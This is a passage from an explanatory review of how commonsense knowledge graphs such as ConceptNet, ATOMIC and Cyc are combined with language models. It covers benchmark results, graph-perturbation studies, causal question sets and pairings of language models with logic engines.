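The path leads to a sensible answer, but it relies on the fact that people close their eyes, which is unrelated to sitting near a television. The program would still get the question right, so its test score would not reveal the mistake.

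Word matching also ignores negation. One question in CommonsenseQA is "Where would I not want a fox?", and the answer is a hen house. The program finds "fox" and retrieves the same triples it would for a question about where foxes live. Lin and colleagues report that KagNet can choose exactly the wrong answer to questions like this.

In the fourth step, KagNet represents each concept i as a list of numbers, v<sub>i</sub>, and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of its neighbours:

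$$v_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(A\,v_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} B\,v_j\right)$$

The sum is over the concept's n<sub>i</sub> neighbours, A and B are matrices of weights learned in training (each round has its own), and σ is a fixed function applied to the result. If the neighbours of "close" mostly concern distance, the numbers representing "close" move towards that meaning. The formula doesn't use the labels on the edges, but a second network processes the labelled paths and weights some more heavily than others.

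A model can do worse with poorly retrieved knowledge than with none. On one set of test questions, KagNet scored 55.3 percent without its path filter, slightly below the 55.8 percent the language model scored alone. With the filter, KagNet scored 57.2 percent.

### ConceptNet on CommonsenseQA

CommonsenseQA has 12,102 questions with five options each. Guessing would score 20 percent, and people score 88.9 percent. The table shows KagNet's results with different language models.

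| Language model | Questions | Without ConceptNet | With ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1,241 (team's own test set) | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| BERT-Base | 1,241 (team's own test set) | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| BERT-Large | 1,241 (team's own test set) | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| BERT-Large | 1,140 (official test set) | 56.7% | 58.9% |
| RoBERTa | 1,221 (development set) | 77.5% | 77.6% |

Adding ConceptNet raised the score every time, but each score has a margin of error of two to three points. With RoBERTa, a later model trained on much more text than BERT, the gain was one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions. Replacing BERT-Large with RoBERTa added 15 points on the same development questions, compared with two points from adding ConceptNet to BERT-Large.

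Lin and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa had reached a limit set by biases in the test. Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. In a question about what travelling from new place to new place is likely to be, "exhilarating" is marked correct and "exhausting" is marked wrong.

The version of KagNet trained on CommonsenseQA scored 59.0 percent on SWAG, which asks what happens next in a described situation. BERT-Large with the same training scored 56.5 percent. This is better evidence about everyday events, because the test had 20,000 questions that the model had not trained on.

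CommonsenseQA is a weaker test of reasoning about events. Oltramari and colleagues classified 596 of its 1,221 development questions as depending on where something is, and only 334 as depending on causes, prerequisites, subevents or desires. Their program, which retrieved ConceptNet triples, raised the overall score from 64.1 to 67.3 percent. On the 194 questions about causes, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.6 percent, or about eight more correct answers.

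Training the same program on ATOMIC lowered its overall score to 61.2 percent. The program did slightly better on desires but worse on prerequisites and subevents, even though ATOMIC covers what happens before and after an event. Oltramari and colleagues suggest that such training pulls a model towards the resource's subject matter and style, which hurts performance when the test differs from the resource. Retrieved triples are safer because the model can give them little weight.

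### ATOMIC on Social IQa

Each Social IQa item has a description of a social situation, a question about it and three possible answers. In one example, Robin plays a hero fighting a villain in a school play, and the question is how others would feel afterwards. Models often failed to choose "hopeful that Robin will succeed" over "sorry for the villain".

Oltramari and colleagues turned triples into multiple-choice practice questions and trained RoBERTa-Large on them. They did not train it on the tests' own training questions. To answer a test question, the model combined the situation with each option and selected the combination whose words it could predict best. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tests. The ConceptNet column also includes WordNet, Visual Genome and part of Wikidata.

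| Test | No extra training | ATOMIC | ConceptNet and others | All combined | Test's own training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 78.5 |
| Social IQa | 47.3 | 63.1 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 76.6 |
| aNLI (gaps in stories) | 65.5 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 67.6 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 57.5 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 79.3 |

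The two largest gains are on the two tests directly linked to these resources. Crowd workers wrote the CommonsenseQA questions to distinguish between concepts that ConceptNet links to the same starting concept. Social IQa takes its situations from ATOMIC, and its nine question templates correspond to ATOMIC's nine relations. Training a model on ATOMIC triples therefore gives it material very similar to the Social IQa test.

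CommonsenseQA and Social IQa were built from these resources, which makes the resources much more likely to contain something relevant to the questions. Lin and colleagues found more than one ConceptNet term in over 98 percent of their question-answer pairs. But the resources don't simply provide the answers, because ConceptNet also supplied some of the wrong options in CommonsenseQA, and crowd workers wrote the answers in Social IQa.

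The practice may also have helped regardless of the facts in it. On CommonsenseQA, practice with ATOMIC raised scores by 19 points, compared with 23 for ConceptNet and the other resources, even though ATOMIC contains almost nothing about where things are. As with knowledge models, training may mainly have improved how the model expressed knowledge it already contained. Content mattered more on Social IQa, where ATOMIC's gain was twice as large as that of the other resources.

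Of the five tests, aNLI is the fairest for everyday events. Each question gives the beginning and end of a story, and the model must choose which of two events is the more plausible explanation. The stories came from neither ConceptNet nor ATOMIC, yet training on ATOMIC added about five points, compared with 20 from training on aNLI's own questions.

### Do the models use what the graph says?

If a model reasons from ConceptNet's statements, it should do worse when those statements no longer make sense. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained two graph-based models with the real ConceptNet and then replaced it with scrambled versions for the test. They used CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. These are the results for one of the models, MHGRN:

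| Graph used in the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (language model alone) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Edges redirected to unconnected concepts | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Graph's output set to zero | 54.0% | 66.4% |

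On OpenBookQA, the content of the graph hardly mattered. The model kept almost all of the gain with only ten edges left, and more than two thirds with no information from the graph. The benefit must have come mostly from training with the graph, perhaps because this changed how the language model learned.

On CommonsenseQA, however, simple scrambling wiped out the gain, so the model did use something in ConceptNet. The model kept a little over half of the gain when the trained program replaced relations with implausible ones. For example, the program might change (print, Antonym, handwritten) to (print, NotDesires, handwritten). But Raman and colleagues had trained this program to preserve the model's accuracy, and it left the connections between concepts in place. The result shows that the relations don't have to make sense to people, but not that the model would do equally well with any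 relations.

The same study tested whether the paths that a model weights most heavily explain its answers. Three people rated paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original ConceptNet scored about 0.36 for making sense and only about 0.1 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, but with relevance scores this low, they can rarely have found the paths helpful.

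In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for such results. Their very simple "graph neural counter" outperformed all existing graph networks on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and they conclude that the more elaborate networks may do little more than count. In the television example, counting would favour an option with many links to "watch tv", "sitting" and "pain", even if some links used the wrong meaning of a word.

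Six months earlier, *QA-GNN* (2021) had made the case for graph networks. It describes logical queries such as one for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup:

$$V_?.\ \exists V:\ \text{Located}(\text{Europe}, V) \wedge \neg\text{Held}(\text{World Cup}, V) \wedge \text{President}(V, V_?)$$

Here V is a country and V<sub>?</sub> is the person to find. On queries of this kind, a language model with a graph network did significantly better than a language model alone. Both findings can be true, because a graph network may be able to follow a complicated query, while counting earns good scores on the popular question sets. Raman and colleagues also see a practical advantage in their results, since a model that tolerates a noisy graph could be useful where nobody has time to clean one.

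### Do triples help newer models?

The experiments so far used models that are now several generations old. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, added ConceptNet relations to the prompts of six small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a dog is jumping with a ball in its mouth, it follows that an animal has a ball, but not that a cat has one.

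Simply adding the relations made almost no difference. On 1,104 difficult sentence pairs, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 59.98 to 59.78 percent (about two fewer correct answers), and Phi-3 Medium's rose from 76.81 to 77.26 percent (about five more).

A more elaborate method raised the two scores to 63.49 and 77.89 percent. The researchers sorted the relations into four groups, such as those that lead to a more general concept and those that mark a difference. They asked the model the same question once for each group and used a decision tree to combine the answers. On another set of sentences, this method improved Llama 3.1's score by more than 11 points. But the decision tree, unlike the model alone, had been trained on correctly labelled examples. The study compares the methods in detail on only one dataset, where a majority vote among the same four answers did no better than the model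 alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to correct the model's recurring errors.

Concept linking also remained a problem. In the study's worked example, the relations from ConceptNet include the claim that a long-sleeved white shirt is a T-shirt.

Conversation is a more natural setting for knowledge about events. In *Reasoning in Action*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) used COMET to infer what speakers might want, feel or do next. Their program then searched the million or so sentences in GenericsKB for those that fit both the conversation and these inferences. It moved between sentences through shared concepts, in up to three steps. ChatGPT received the results and wrote a reply.

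The table shows average ratings for replies to everyday conversations. In the middle column, ChatGPT used its own commonsense inferences instead of retrieved sentences.

| Quality | ChatGPT alone | With its own inferences | With retrieved knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 4.09 | 3.89 | 4.08 |
| Informative | 3.65 | 3.66 | 4.01 |
| Creative | 2.56 | 3.12 | 3.59 |
| Logical | 2.62 | 2.85 | 3.19 |

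Retrieval made the replies more informative, but about half of the gain in creativity and 40 percent of the gain in logic appeared without any outside resource. ChatGPT also gave the first set of ratings, which three people then revised, so its scores may have influenced theirs. The ratings don't measure whether the replies were correct.

Liu and colleagues also report that their retrieved knowledge matched the logic of human conversations better than ChatGPT's inferences did, by 81 to 56 percent. Like the earlier tests, this comparison treats events inferred by an event-centred knowledge graph as the correct answers, which favours a method that starts from COMET's inferences. Without COMET, their method's score fell to 57 percent.

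### Causal questions about real people

Some questions require both encyclopedic facts and everyday inference. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) collects 15,000 of them, including why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. One correct answer is that An was born in 2003, after Choi became president in 1979. Others are that An is not a South Korean citizen and that Choi did not take office through a public election.

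To build the collection, the team had GPT-5.1 write general rules, such as when a person needs no visa to attend an event. Two annotators checked each rule. Software then filled in names and facts from Wikidata, so Wikidata contains every fact the questions require. The annotators also looked for further correct answers.

GPT-4o judged whether each response matched a listed answer. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for little-known and well-known names. The last two rows show results for GPT-5.1 with Wikidata added. KGR checks the model's claims against Wikidata, and KB-Binder translates the question into a Wikidata query.

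| System | Little-known names | Well-known names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.1 with KGR | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.1 with KB-Binder | 18.5 | 20.5 |

Checking claims against Wikidata barely changed GPT-5.1's results, and relying on database queries made them far worse. A query can return An's year of birth and the year Choi took office, but Wikidata has no rule that people can't vote before they are born.

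Questions about little-known names were slightly harder for every system, but even the best model missed nearly a third of the questions about well-known names, so obscure facts can't be the main difficulty. Some answers marked wrong may have been right, because the team kept an additional answer only if both annotators had thought of it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

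To build the questions, Toroghi and colleagues had a language model propose the commonsense rules, citing such models' near-perfect results on tests about general concepts. They took the facts from Wikidata because language models make factual errors. For this purpose, they considered an encyclopedic database a more useful supplement to a language model than another collection of everyday rules.

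### Pairing language models with logic

A logic engine could in principle supply the step that a database query lacks. Lenat and Marcus suggest five ways to combine Cyc with language models:

- Each system could check the other's statements.
- Cyc could generate millions or billions of statements that are true by default, as training text for language models.
- A language model could translate English into CycL, and Cyc could correct the translation.
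- Cyc could draw further conclusions from a conversation and pass them to the language model.
- Cyc could document the reasoning and sources behind an answer.

Most of this was only a proposal in 2023. For the third idea, the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked convincing at first, but in it the date touched the object, "you" was missing and several predicates were used incorrectly. Lenat and Marcus still thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair such a translation than to start from English alone. For the fifth idea, they cite medical work with the Cleveland Clinic that used Cyc to explain statistical correlations rather than a language model's answers.

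Other researchers have built working combinations with a simpler logic engine. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes applications of s(CASP), an open-source program that starts from a question and works backwards through rules to the facts. In a restaurant chatbot, a language model translates the customer's messages into logical statements. The logic engine identifies missing information, such as the customer's budget, then chooses a restaurant and explains the choice. Another system plans household tasks in a simulated home, often in less than a second.

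The logic can capture some everyday constraints simply. For example, one rule is that nobody can sit and stand at the same time. If someone asks a seated person to turn on a light across the room, the program can conclude that the seated person has to stand up first.

These systems show that the combination works for particular tasks, but not that a large commonsense resource improves it, because the household planner gets its information from the simulation and the restaurant chatbot uses rules written for its own job. Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that developers often keep logic programs small and specialised so that they run fast enough, which leaves out useful context. They rate s(CASP) as fully meeting 17 of 18 requirements for trustworthy AI, compared with seven for Cyc and four for deep learning. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements of how the logic engine affects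 a language model's accuracy.

### Inspection and correction

Being able to inspect and correct a system is valuable even if its accuracy stays the same. The following rules from Tudor and colleagues write out the earlier default that birds fly, with penguins as the exception ("ab" stands for "abnormal"):

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- penguin(X).
```

If the program concludes that an ostrich can fly, a person can read the chain of reasoning, see that an exception is missing and add one that applies to every ostrich.

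The other three methods offer less control. With retrieval, people can see and correct the triples the model received, but they can't be sure that the model used them. Graph networks show which paths had the most weight, but the ratings by Raman and colleagues suggest that these paths often explain little. Errors learned from extra training data are the hardest to correct. For British users, an editor can easily change ATOMIC's entry about dialling 911, but a model already trained on it would need further training.

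Logic makes the reasoning visible, but not necessarily the language model's translation of the request into logic. If a customer asks for somewhere "not too expensive" and the model leaves out the "not", the logic engine will give a valid argument for the wrong restaurant. The customer could correct this only if the chatbot also showed its translation of the request.
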